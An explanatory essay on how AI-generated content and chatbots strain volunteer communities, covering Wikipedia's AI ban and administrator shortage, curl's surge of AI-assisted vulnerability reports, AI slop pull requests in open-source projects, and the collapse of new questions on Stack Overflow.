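Wikipedia's editors were using machine learning against bad edits long before they had to deal with chatbots. ClueBot NG has been removing vandalism since 2010, and in 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, introduced a system that scores the quality of edits. Both spare volunteers much tedious work. One editor has now built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, the slow part of a cleanup. Lebleu says it still makes mistakes, so a person has to check the result, but even an imperfect tool could help an editor choose which three of 20 citations to open first.

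Language models can also help writers. In 2023, some experienced editors found them useful for starting articles, and the community thought a total ban would be too harsh. Wiki Education still recommends them for finding sources, identifying gaps in articles and commenting on human-written drafts. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has suggested using AI to explain to newcomers why reviewers rejected their drafts. Volunteers often don't have time to do this properly, and better explanations might keep some newcomers from giving up.

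Some editors who support the ban also accept much of this. Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay on the problems AI would cause, told Adair that the new guideline "still recognizes that large language models have utility". Others, such as the veteran editor David Lovett, want a stricter guideline.

An editor who knows the subject and checks every source can probably write a good article with a chatbot's help. The ban blocks these articles along with bad ones. The main argument for the ban is that reviewers can't tell a careful editor from a careless one without checking the sources themselves. That argument will weaken if tools for comparing claims with sources become reliable, because an editor could then attach proof that the citations support the article's claims.

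Stricter rules also lead to false accusations. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article and filing complaints without success. This is one person's side of a dispute, but some false accusations are inevitable if people enforce rules based on writing style.

### AskHistorians and the problem of proving you are human

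False accusations are a bigger worry on AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts give long answers to questions about history. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities and helps moderate the forum, describes its experience in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). The moderators have always removed jokes, bare links and short answers. Reddit's votes favor whoever answers first, which also makes them a messy source of preference data. A good historical answer takes time to write, but a chatbot can answer at length within seconds, so an AI-written answer can collect the early votes while looking like an expert's work.

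The moderators now have to judge whether a person wrote an answer, as well as whether it shows expertise. Users have started accusing one another of being bots or using AI, and one of the accused was a famous historian who had contributed for years. According to Gilbert, the targets are often people who learned English as a second language, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities.

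The moderators delete such accusations when users make them in public, but they have also banned real people they took for bots and wrongly told others that they had used AI. The forum permits some uses of AI and lets people appeal. Even so, Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false accusation. Because the forum depends on a limited number of experts, losing one could do more damage than leaving up a few bad answers.

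Gilbert, who moderates an unusually strict forum, calls moderation "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun". This is good evidence of what the work is like there, but it doesn't include counts of removals, appeals or hours before and after ChatGPT, so it can't show how much the work has grown. Moderators of forums that allow jokes and short answers may have noticed much less change.

### Are Wikipedia's administrators running out?

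Only administrators can delete pages on Wikipedia, which makes them a bottleneck for the new rules. They are unpaid and elected by other editors. English Wikipedia had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011 and now has slightly more than 800, some of them inactive. The number of regular contributors stayed at about 40,000 over roughly the same period, so most of the fall seems to have causes other than a loss of contributors. Much of it also happened before ChatGPT was released.

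For *The block log* (2025), Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime Wikipedia volunteer, looked for signs of strain in the public records of all 20 million blocks on English Wikipedia over two decades. A block stops an account or internet address from editing. The number of blocks rose sharply in recent years, but Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (2026) explains that bots caused the increase by automatically blocking proxies, services that hide a user's identity. One bot made more blocks than anyone else in the site's history. The total is therefore a very poor measure of how many people administrators have had to deal with.

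Excluding the proxy blocks, vandalism used to account for most blocks and now accounts for about a quarter. Blocks for advertising and for running several accounts to manipulate articles have become more common. Administrators increasingly give a general reason such as "disruption", and the average block lasts longer. McGrady suggests that they are saving time in a way that hurts newcomers, who may not understand what they did wrong. That is plausible, but "disruption" is also on a menu of ready-made reasons, which makes it the easiest choice even when administrators aren't busy. The study doesn't separate out blocks for misusing AI.

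The work is also very unevenly distributed. For many years, the most active 10% of Wikipedia administrators made about 80% of the blocks. Techdirt reports that their share fell to 37% in 2024, largely because one prolific administrator's activity changed.

In *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, a study of administrators, Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026) at the Wikimedia Foundation analyzed the records of 284 language editions since 2018. They also surveyed more than 800 current administrators and 2,000 eligible editors in six languages, and interviewed 12 current and former administrators. More than half of the editions had gained administrators, but nearly two-thirds of the 21 editions with at least 20 active administrators a month had lost some.

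The number of administrators fell mainly because too few people were replacing those who left. Administrators were leaving at about the same rate as before. Many eligible editors knew little about the role or didn't want it, and the requirements were often unclear. Candidates also have to answer questions in public while other editors argue over whether they deserve the job, which many find stressful. Existing administrators remained highly motivated.

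This is the best evidence that AI hasn't exhausted Wikipedia's administrators, but most of it predates the worst of the problem. The researchers began recruiting interviewees in October 2024, ten months before Wikipedia introduced speedy deletion for AI-written pages. They also tried to reach former administrators who had left Wikipedia completely, but none replied. Anyone who had quit from exhaustion would probably have been in that group.

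More recent reports are gloomier. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes one reviewer who, during the debate over speedy deletion, described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and another who said that fake references took "an incredible amount of experienced editor time" to clean up. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, someone describes editors as "overwhelmed" by the growing number of administrative reports about language models. People who want a new rule have a reason to stress the problem, but they also know it firsthand from reading the drafts.

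Researchers could answer part of this question from Wikipedia's public records. They could measure how many drafts each reviewer handles and how long drafts wait, and check whether the editors who do the most AI cleanup stop editing sooner than similar editors who do less. AI might also discourage eligible editors from applying to become administrators, if they see what administrators now have to deal with. Departure rates wouldn't show this, but a new survey of eligible editors could.

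## Are AI-written code and bug reports wearing out open-source maintainers?

The maintainers of curl count the security reports they receive, but nobody counts the hours Wikipedia's editors spend on AI-written text. Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and there may be 30 billion copies of it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, describes its troubles with AI on his blog and in a weekly email. During 2025, people sent curl a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. In 2026 the reports became mostly accurate, but the maintainers ended up with more work than before.

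Some of that work is paid. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg says that he has worked on curl full-time since 2019, and that companies with support contracts make this possible for him and some of his colleagues. He also works late every night, and nobody counts those hours.

### Reports of flaws that didn't exist

In September 2025, curl's seven-member security team received three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The team first checks whether a report is valid and how urgent it is, which can take hours or days and usually involves several people. Most reports fail at this stage. When one describes a real vulnerability, the team writes a patch, works out which earlier change introduced the flaw, publishes a detailed advisory, and assigns the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog.

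In May 2025, someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to load web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

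By February 2026, he estimated that one report in 20 or 30 described a real vulnerability, down from one in six. He suspected that people were submitting reports for the money, since curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. A one-in-30 chance of $500 is worth about $17, which is good pay for a minute of work, though a careless reporter's chances were surely worse.

Curl ended its bounty program at the end of January 2026, but it is hard to tell how much this helped. On February 4, Stenberg thought it might not make much difference, but three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that far fewer reports were arriving. Curl had also moved its reporting system from the bounty company HackerOne to GitHub, and some senders may not have found the new one. Bounties also don't explain the problem everywhere. At one of Stenberg's talks, someone in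 the audience described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

### Accurate reports, and twice as many

Curl went back to HackerOne on March 1, without the bounty, and the false reports did not return. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that nearly all the senders had used AI. Between 15% and 16% of the submissions described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before people started using AI, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Better models probably explain the improvement, though ending the bounty may also have driven away people who cared only about the money.

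AI tools had been finding real flaws in curl since the previous summer, and some of the best AI-assisted reports arrived in the same months as some of the worst. A Google team reported a flaw in August 2025, and that autumn two security researchers sent lists of more than 400 possible problems. The first list alone led to about 50 fixes.

By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg spent almost all his days on them, and his wife expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), he announced that the project would accept none in July. Customers with support contracts would still get help.

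*What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers felt relieved within days of starting the break and returned to pull requests and parts of the code they had been neglecting. No company bought a support contract to get around the closure. Stenberg concluded that companies weren't worried, but they may also have been used to getting curl's security work for free.

After curl reopened in August, reports only trickled in at first, according to Stenberg's August 23, 2026 weekly email. His September 13 email describes clearing the inbox, with 13 confirmed vulnerabilities, just before another wave arrived. In October the project moved up its next release because of one serious flaw, Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Curl had not published one that severe since 2023. By the October 14 release, the count had risen from 22 to 24, which Stenberg's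 October 9 email calls a record for a single release cycle. The cycle was also two weeks shorter than usual.

Reports then began arriving at about ten a day, according to Stenberg's email of October 24. On October 26, curl began asking people to report minor flaws publicly on GitHub and kept only serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the main maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink of what we can muster".

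Stenberg did not expect handling each report in public to take less effort, but he hoped more people would share the work. Outsiders can comment on whether a flaw is real, as he explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), and can propose or check a fix. People were already using AI to examine each published fix for similar mistakes that curl's developers had missed, and the new system lets them do this before the release. But attackers can read the reports too, which gives them a little longer to exploit a flaw before curl's users receive the fix.

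The number of reports has varied a lot since then. People submitted more than 50 in the first few weeks, according to Stenberg's email of November 14. They submitted eight the following week, none of which identified a real vulnerability.

### Why better reports mean more work

A simple formula shows how the load could rise as the reports improved. Suppose a project receives *V* reports a week, triage takes *t* hours each, a share *p* turn out to be real vulnerabilities, and each of those takes another *f* hours to fix and document. The weekly load is then

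*L* = *V*(*t* + *pf*)

The curl project publishes rough figures for *V* and *p* but not for the hours, so the table below assumes two hours for triage and ten for a fix, combined across everyone involved.

| Period | Reports a week | Confirmed share | Triage hours | Fixing hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false reports, late 2025 | 3.5 | 4% | 7.0 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Mostly accurate reports, spring 2026 | 7 | 15.5% | 14.0 | 10.9 | 24.9 |

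The number of reports doubled, but the load roughly tripled, because a larger share of the reports were valid and had to be fixed, while false ones only had to be rejected. On these assumptions, fixing alone took more time in 2026 than triage and fixing together had taken in 2025, so even a perfect filter for false reports would not have returned the maintainers to their old workload.

The load rises whatever hours are assumed for each task. It grows by a factor of 2.2 if a fix takes no longer than triage, and by 3.6 if a fix takes ten times as long. The calculation assumes that triage takes equally long in both periods. Accurate reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which saves time, but they are also repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, so they take longer to read.

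The formula also leaves out reports that describe an ordinary bug instead of a vulnerability. These made up about 43% of curl's security reports earlier in 2026. If each takes two hours to fix, they add six hours a week and bring the total to about 31.

The work is at least better than before, with 44% of the maintainers' time going into fixing vulnerabilities in the second row of the table, compared with about 17% in the first. Each fix also closes a security hole that attackers could have found with the same tools. This makes the reports much harder to refuse, even though it doesn't give the maintainers more time. People often advise Stenberg to ignore the "slop". He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed.

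### Found by AI, fixed by people

Anthropic had found the serious flaw that curl fixed in October, so curl's maintainers signed up for its new OSS-Scanner service, which looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. On November 5, they received an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers assessed the list.

They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of the lowest severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one suggested a patch that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The scanner therefore found a real bug in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Some of the difference is because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability.

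Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right. More often, someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. By November 18, nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Anthropic then sent 25 more findings in early December. According to Stenberg's email of December 5, the maintainers postponed these until after their next release, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish.

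A company can scan more projects by buying more computing, but that doesn't give Stenberg more evenings to handle the reports. If fixes lag behind reports for long, the project accumulates known weaknesses, some of them public.

Some of these bugs may not be worth fixing. Users normally report a problem because it affected them, while AI tools often find bugs in combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg said he might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. But it takes triage to tell trivial bugs from serious ones, and the same company's tools had found curl's worst flaw in three years.

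Curl's maintainers can't easily dismiss even minor vulnerabilities. If they refuse to give a real one a catalog number, the person who found it can appeal, and someone else will assign the number. The maintainers would then have to deal with it anyway.

### How common is this elsewhere?

When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from more than 25 other projects said they were also getting more and better AI-assisted security reports. The projects included Firefox, the Linux kernel and Django, whose username bug became a benchmark task. The poll was informal, and maintainers with no complaints had less reason to answer.

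The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). On average, they estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they received were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third.

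Maintainers of these larger projects ranked burnout as their top worry about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects ranked code quality first. Having more reviewers evidently doesn't solve the problem, since large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews.

These figures are estimates, and the category "low quality or AI-generated" covers careless patches written by people as well as excellent ones written by models. The survey is better evidence that maintainers feel overloaded than of how much slop they receive.

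In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as slop. They searched titles and labels in 10,000 popular, mature code repositories for terms such as "slop" or "AI spam", and found 1,786 such pull requests after removing false matches. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed about level until the study period ended in July.

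All of these came from 76 repositories. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. Together, those two supplied 42% of the total. The median across the 76 repositories was between four and five.

The count is a lower bound, because it misses maintainers who close a bad pull request without calling it slop, or who delete it. The word was also becoming more common, so some of the increase may reflect a change in vocabulary. Still, if a third of all submissions to large projects were worthless, maintainers in more than 76 of these 10,000 repositories would probably have used the word.

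Maintainers accepted fewer than 1% of the flagged pull requests. An earlier study, from before AI coding tools existed, found that projects accepted about 85% of pull requests. The typical flagged pull request changed two files, the same as in the earlier study, so a maintainer can't recognize slop by its size.

They rejected half of the cases within about six and a half hours. If each took ten minutes of actual work, which is a guess, all 1,786 took about 300 hours over two years, and the 454 at Transformers took about 76. That is a small amount for most projects, but time isn't the only burden. Verschelde, of the game engine Godot, called AI slop "increasingly draining and demoralizing" for its maintainers.

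In 439 cases, the maintainer gave no reason for the rejection, which Raskin and colleagues consider a possible sign of fatigue. But 339 of these cases were at Transformers and Click, so the pattern may mostly reflect how those two teams prefer to work. At the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason in only about one case in ten.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, the study that argues AI tools weaken an old restraint on submissions, looked for a broader effect across 294 repositories by projecting earlier trends forward and comparing the projections with what happened. According to Raskin and colleagues' summary of the results, the number of pull requests rose in 2025 and the share that maintainers accepted fell, with a larger drop for people who contributed only once.

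An influx of slop would produce this pattern, but so could overloaded maintainers rejecting or neglecting decent work, especially from strangers. We can't tell which explanation is right from the acceptance rate alone.

### Have maintainers quit?

There is good evidence that many maintainers are tired, but little evidence that AI has made them leave. Stenberg wrote in an email on October 16, 2026 that Daniel Gustafsson had stepped down from curl's security team that month, but he gave no reason. Volunteers also leave for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new job or a new child.

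The same email quotes an announcement from Mbed TLS, a library for encrypting internet connections. Its current maintainers will stop working on it in April 2027, and curl plans to drop support for it unless someone takes over. The announcement as quoted doesn't mention AI, but losing maintainers matters whatever the cause, because other projects can't safely depend on encryption software that nobody repairs.

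Curl's experience also suggests that exhaustion can be temporary. The maintainers recovered during their month off, and within weeks they had cut the queue of pull requests and bug reports to its normal length. But by October they again said they were close to their limit.

Meanwhile, curl accepted code from more people in 2026 than in any previous year. The count had passed 200 by November 21, according to an email Stenberg sent that day. Many of these contributors were new to the project and had some help from AI. So curl has enough people willing to contribute but too few experienced people to check their work.

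### Limits on submissions, and who they keep out

GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of pull requests that each outsider can have open, or turn off pull requests altogether. Curl reduced its cap to two in October 2026 because it was receiving many more AI-assisted changes and some contributors didn't seem to understand what they had sent. The cap also applies to people who don't use AI.

A cap works well against one person using an AI agent to open many pull requests, such as the contributor in Raskin and colleagues' study who opened 52 of the flagged ones. It does less to stop many people who each send one. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 people, so at least 60% were somebody's first in that set, and a cap of two would have let all of those through.

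Rules about disclosing AI use depend on honesty. When curl added a question about AI to its security form, people answered truthfully for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work either, because people could open a new account the next day. In Raskin and colleagues' study, contributors disclosed AI use at the start in about 14% of pull requests and after a maintainer asked in fewer than 2%. Maintainers considered all of these submissions slop, so the disclosure rate is probably higher among more careful contributors. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one contributor in five never mentioned using AI.

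About a third of the projects in that survey had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted work, and one in ten banned it. As on Wikipedia, enforcing a ban means deciding whether AI wrote something. In 117 of the flagged cases, the maintainer's stated reason was simply that the change looked AI-generated. Only about 4% of contributors protested a flag or rejection. This may mean maintainers made few mistakes, or that people who had spent little time on a pull request didn't bother to argue.

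Some projects instead look for signs that a contributor is trustworthy. Transformers has a bot that can flag a contributor whose GitHub account is new or who has copied an unusual number of projects in one day. The project has also rejected AI-generated work from a first-time contributor, saying its policy doesn't allow it. Other projects require an existing member to vouch for newcomers before they can contribute.

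These methods save time because they let maintainers reject work without reading it, but this also makes them unfair. A student who opened an account yesterday to fix a bug looks much like someone who opened one to send slop. Newcomers also can't earn a good reputation if a project won't look at their work until they have one. Asking for proof that a change works, such as a test or a screenshot, seems fairer because newcomers can provide it, though AI tools are getting better at producing such proof too.

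A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each security report and paying back $20 if it was real. This would deter people who send reports at random, but it would also deter many useful reports. A reporter would need to be right at least half the time to break even, and only about 15% of curl's reports describe real vulnerabilities even now. Someone who found an ordinary bug would lose $10 for reporting it as a vulnerability.

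AI can also help with the checking. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use it this way, often to summarize a change or look for mistakes in its logic. People who use AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40%. In the earlier calculation, cutting curl's triage time by 40% would reduce the load in spring 2026 from about 25 hours a week to 19. Cutting the fixing time by 40% as well would reduce it to 15, still well above the 8.4 hours of 2025. The savings may be smaller for difficult work, since about one developer in five said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

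Curl uses AI reviewers in addition to human ones. Stenberg finds that people give better reviews overall, partly because they keep changes consistent with the design of the rest of the code. But the bots can often find another mistake or two after the human reviewers have run out of objections. This improves the code but doesn't save the maintainers much time.

More paid staff would help, and Stenberg has repeatedly asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts. New volunteers could help too, but the same people who read the reports would first have to train them. Most maintainers in the survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get started, yet more said that newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less.

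Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing other people's changes to curl, but so far he thinks this is worth it because the team is growing. The public reports also give newcomers plenty of small problems to work on. By late November 2026, 14 people had each made at least ten changes to curl that year, and five of them were newcomers.

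## Do people stop contributing when chatbots answer their questions?

In 2026, the open-source project curl accepted code from more people than ever, while the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow almost stopped getting questions. Programmers now often ask a chatbot when they are stuck, and the answer stays in a private chat where others with the same problem can't find it. According to the paradox of reuse, a community weakens when others reuse its work without sending people back, so similar declines should appear elsewhere. But Wikipedia seems to have lost readers much faster than editors, and the best-known prediction of decline in open-source software comes from a theoretical model.

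### From 207,000 questions a month to 969

People asked about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month. They asked about 109,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The site shrank faster after 2022, according to the yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

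| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The recent monthly counts aren't exact. Both articles used the site's public database, which leaves out deleted questions. In August, PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by late October the database showed 1,175, presumably because people had deleted some. Deletion can't explain why the count for December 2025 rose from 3,314 to 4,166 between the same two articles. These differences are large for a single month but small compared with a fall of more than 99%.

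The counts also cover only new questions. People can still read the site's roughly 24 million older questions and their 36 million answers.

### How much of the fall did ChatGPT cause?

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Without them, any change on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be attributed to ChatGPT, whatever its cause. Two of the four sites were for programmers, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, deal with university-level and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at.

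Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. Suppose posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the others. Stack Overflow would then have 70% of its old posts where the comparison suggests it should have 90%, so the estimated effect would be a fall of 22%. The researchers did this with weekly counts of questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023, using the equation

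log(posts) = site effect + week effect + *β*

where *β* applies only to Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. The site effect allows for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect for anything that hit all of them at once, such as a holiday. They estimated *β* at −0.163, which means 15% fewer posts on average over the six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and by the end of April 2023 it had settled at about 25%.

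This estimate is right only if, without ChatGPT, posts on Stack Overflow would have changed by the same proportion as posts on the other sites. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the sites had moved in similar ways before the release. The result held when they allowed each site its own long-term trend, used data going back to 2019, or dropped the Russian and Chinese sites.

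Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT by disguising their location, and some mathematicians probably tried it too. The comparison sites would have lost posts as well, making the effect on Stack Overflow look smaller than it was. The researchers therefore treat their 25% estimate as a minimum.

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found similar figures using several other methods, with a fall that averaged 14% and grew to 28% by May 2023, but it counted only questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated an average fall of 10% for questions alone, and that estimate is statistically weaker than their main one.

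Both studies end in mid-2023, and researchers can't simply extend the comparison to 2026. People in Russia and China soon had good language models, and the models got much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer show what would have happened without AI. The 25% estimate covers only the first six months, before most of the fall.

Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. By a rough calculation, people would have asked about 58,000 questions in September 2026 if the decline had continued at that rate from November 2022. They actually asked 969. It is hard to think of anything other than AI that could explain most of that gap.

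### Were people leaving anyway?

The best alternative explanation is that Stack Overflow had driven people away. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the steady decline to about June 2020 and says that criticism of the site's moderation had been growing since 2018. Moderators closed off-topic and duplicate questions, and newcomers struggled to write questions that stayed open. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, in which 49% ran into an obstacle such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025) points out that the site had trouble keeping its users even before ChatGPT.

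In June 2023, moderators also went on strike over the company's policy on AI-generated content. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg cites the strike and later policy changes as reasons not to attribute the whole decline since 2022 to AI. That is fair for the later figures, but the strike began after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied.

Strict moderation alone doesn't explain the timing very well, because people put up with it for years and still asked more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. It probably helps explain why they left so quickly once they had an alternative that answers within seconds and never closes a question as a duplicate.

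Evidence from Reddit's programming forums supports this view. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* found no drop there comparable to the one on Stack Overflow, although programmers on both sites could use ChatGPT. *Good Question! The Effect of Positive Feedback on Contributions* (2026) notes that people on the Reddit forums have stronger social ties. Someone who enjoys talking to other programmers has a reason to keep posting even when a chatbot could answer the question. But this evidence is from soon after ChatGPT's release, so the forums may have declined since.

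The people who answer questions also cut back. Among experienced users and experts, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a larger fall in answers than in questions. They suggest that answering earned people less recognition as the audience shrank. A simpler possibility is that experts had fewer questions to answer. The weekly totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Were the lost questions the easy ones?

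The public record would have lost very little if people had stopped asking only questions that thousands of others had already asked. Evidence from the first months after ChatGPT's release conflicts on whether this is what happened. Using the votes that posts received in their first five weeks, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in the share of good and bad posts. Posts by people with between one and 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%, those by experts with more than 100 fell by 15%, and those by first-time users fell by only 8%. If ChatGPT had mainly replaced beginners' questions, one would expect posts by first-time users to have fallen the most.

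*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found instead that simpler and lower-quality questions were more likely to disappear, and that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially. It also found the strongest effects among inexperienced users. Part of the disagreement may come from how each study measured quality. Votes are a crude measure because few people can judge a difficult question, so few vote on it.

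In a working paper described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. They found that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. This suggests that chatbots replaced routine questions first, although an easy question can also have a new combination of tags.

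The rise in novel questions can't have lasted. If 1,700 extra questions were a 3.9% increase, people must have been asking about 43,000 novel questions a month beforehand. In September 2026 they asked 969 questions of any kind on Stack Overflow, so novel ones had fallen by at least 97%. Whichever study was right about 2023, hard questions have now nearly disappeared from the site too. Chatbots may have become good enough to answer them, or people may have stopped expecting anyone on the site to reply.

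Early on, posts about Python, JavaScript and other widely used programming languages fell more than posts about rarer ones. ChatGPT had been trained on more code in the popular languages and presumably answered questions about them better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues were therefore somewhat optimistic about discussion of the rarer languages, but a site with 969 questions a month can't have much discussion of those languages left either.

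Stack Overflow disagrees that its site is dying. Its senior vice president of community argues that such predictions "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, in its latest survey of more than 30,000 people, 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more often to check the source of an AI's answer.

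That is a reasonable defence of the archive, which people and chatbots still use, but it doesn't apply to new knowledge. If a programmer visits to check a chatbot's answer but doesn't correct or add anything, the page still gets a little more out of date.

### Has Wikipedia lost editors or only readers?

Wikipedia has lost readers too. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because visits from automated crawlers grew by more than human visits fell. The 8% figure depends on telling people and crawlers apart, which is difficult when a crawler is disguised as an ordinary browser.

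English Wikipedia has had roughly 40,000 regular contributors since 2011. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, write that the editor population has been declining since 2007, but the two studies they cite for this are from 2009 and 2013, so the decline those studies describe happened long before chatbots. Zhou and colleagues blame increasingly complicated rules, aggressive quality control and a community that became less welcoming as it matured. Newcomers were less likely to stay if experienced editors undid their work, even for good reason.

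Losing a reader reduces contributions much more directly on Stack Overflow than on Wikipedia. Someone who can't find an answer on Stack Overflow may post a question, which is a contribution in itself and lets others contribute answers. If they ask a chatbot instead, the site loses both the question and the answers. Someone who looks up the population of Peru on Wikipedia normally doesn't edit anything, so if they ask a chatbot instead, Wikipedia usually loses only a page view.

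But some readers eventually become editors, and the effect of losing them would take a long time to show up. Suppose Wikipedia has 40,000 regular editors, and that each year one in ten leaves and 4,000 newcomers replace them. If 8% fewer readers meant 8% fewer newcomers, there would be 320 fewer editors after one year, or less than 1%, and about 1,300 fewer after five. The total would eventually settle 8% lower. The departure rate here is only illustrative, but at any similar rate, a stable number of editors today is weak evidence that losing readers does no harm. The readers who left may also have been less likely than the others to become editors, since people who only want a quick fact seem the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy and the least likely to edit.

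Newcomers who do start editing could also take their questions to a chatbot instead of an experienced editor. English Wikipedia assigns each new account a volunteer mentor at random, and Zhou and colleagues studied the first questions that 34,073 newcomers asked between 2021 and 2026. Each year, between 22% and 28% of all questions to mentors got no reply, so mentors don't seem to have become less responsive since ChatGPT came out.

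About 22% of newcomers who got a reply edited an article in the next two weeks, compared with an estimated 20% of similar newcomers who didn't get one. The difference was about half as large when the researchers measured both groups from the same moment. Replies had a larger effect on newcomers who asked about Wikipedia's rules, and no detectable effect on those who didn't know what to work on. If a chatbot took over all these conversations, Wikipedia would therefore lose perhaps one or two active newcomers in every hundred who ask, and fewer if the chatbot's answers also encouraged people to keep editing.

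### Why open-source software might shrink as more people use it

Open-source software has more in common with Wikipedia than with Stack Overflow, since most people who use a piece of code never contribute to it. But some maintainers depend on users for attention, job offers or paying customers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when users stop visiting. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and letting an AI agent build it. The agent picks and combines open-source packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. The user may never read a package's documentation, report a bug or even learn which packages the agent chose.

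In the model, a developer first pays to write a package without knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to publish it. Publishing costs a further fixed amount, *τ*, for packaging, documentation and upkeep. Each user brings the developer a reward, *π*, which can be money or something like a better reputation. The developer publishes if the package will attract enough users for the rewards to cover *τ*. If the reward per user halves, each package needs twice as many users to be worth publishing. Because the total number of users is limited, the number of published packages is proportional to *π*/*τ*.

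Each user then chooses between working with a package directly and letting an agent do it. The share who use an agent is

*v* = *z*^*θ* / (1 + *z*^*θ*)

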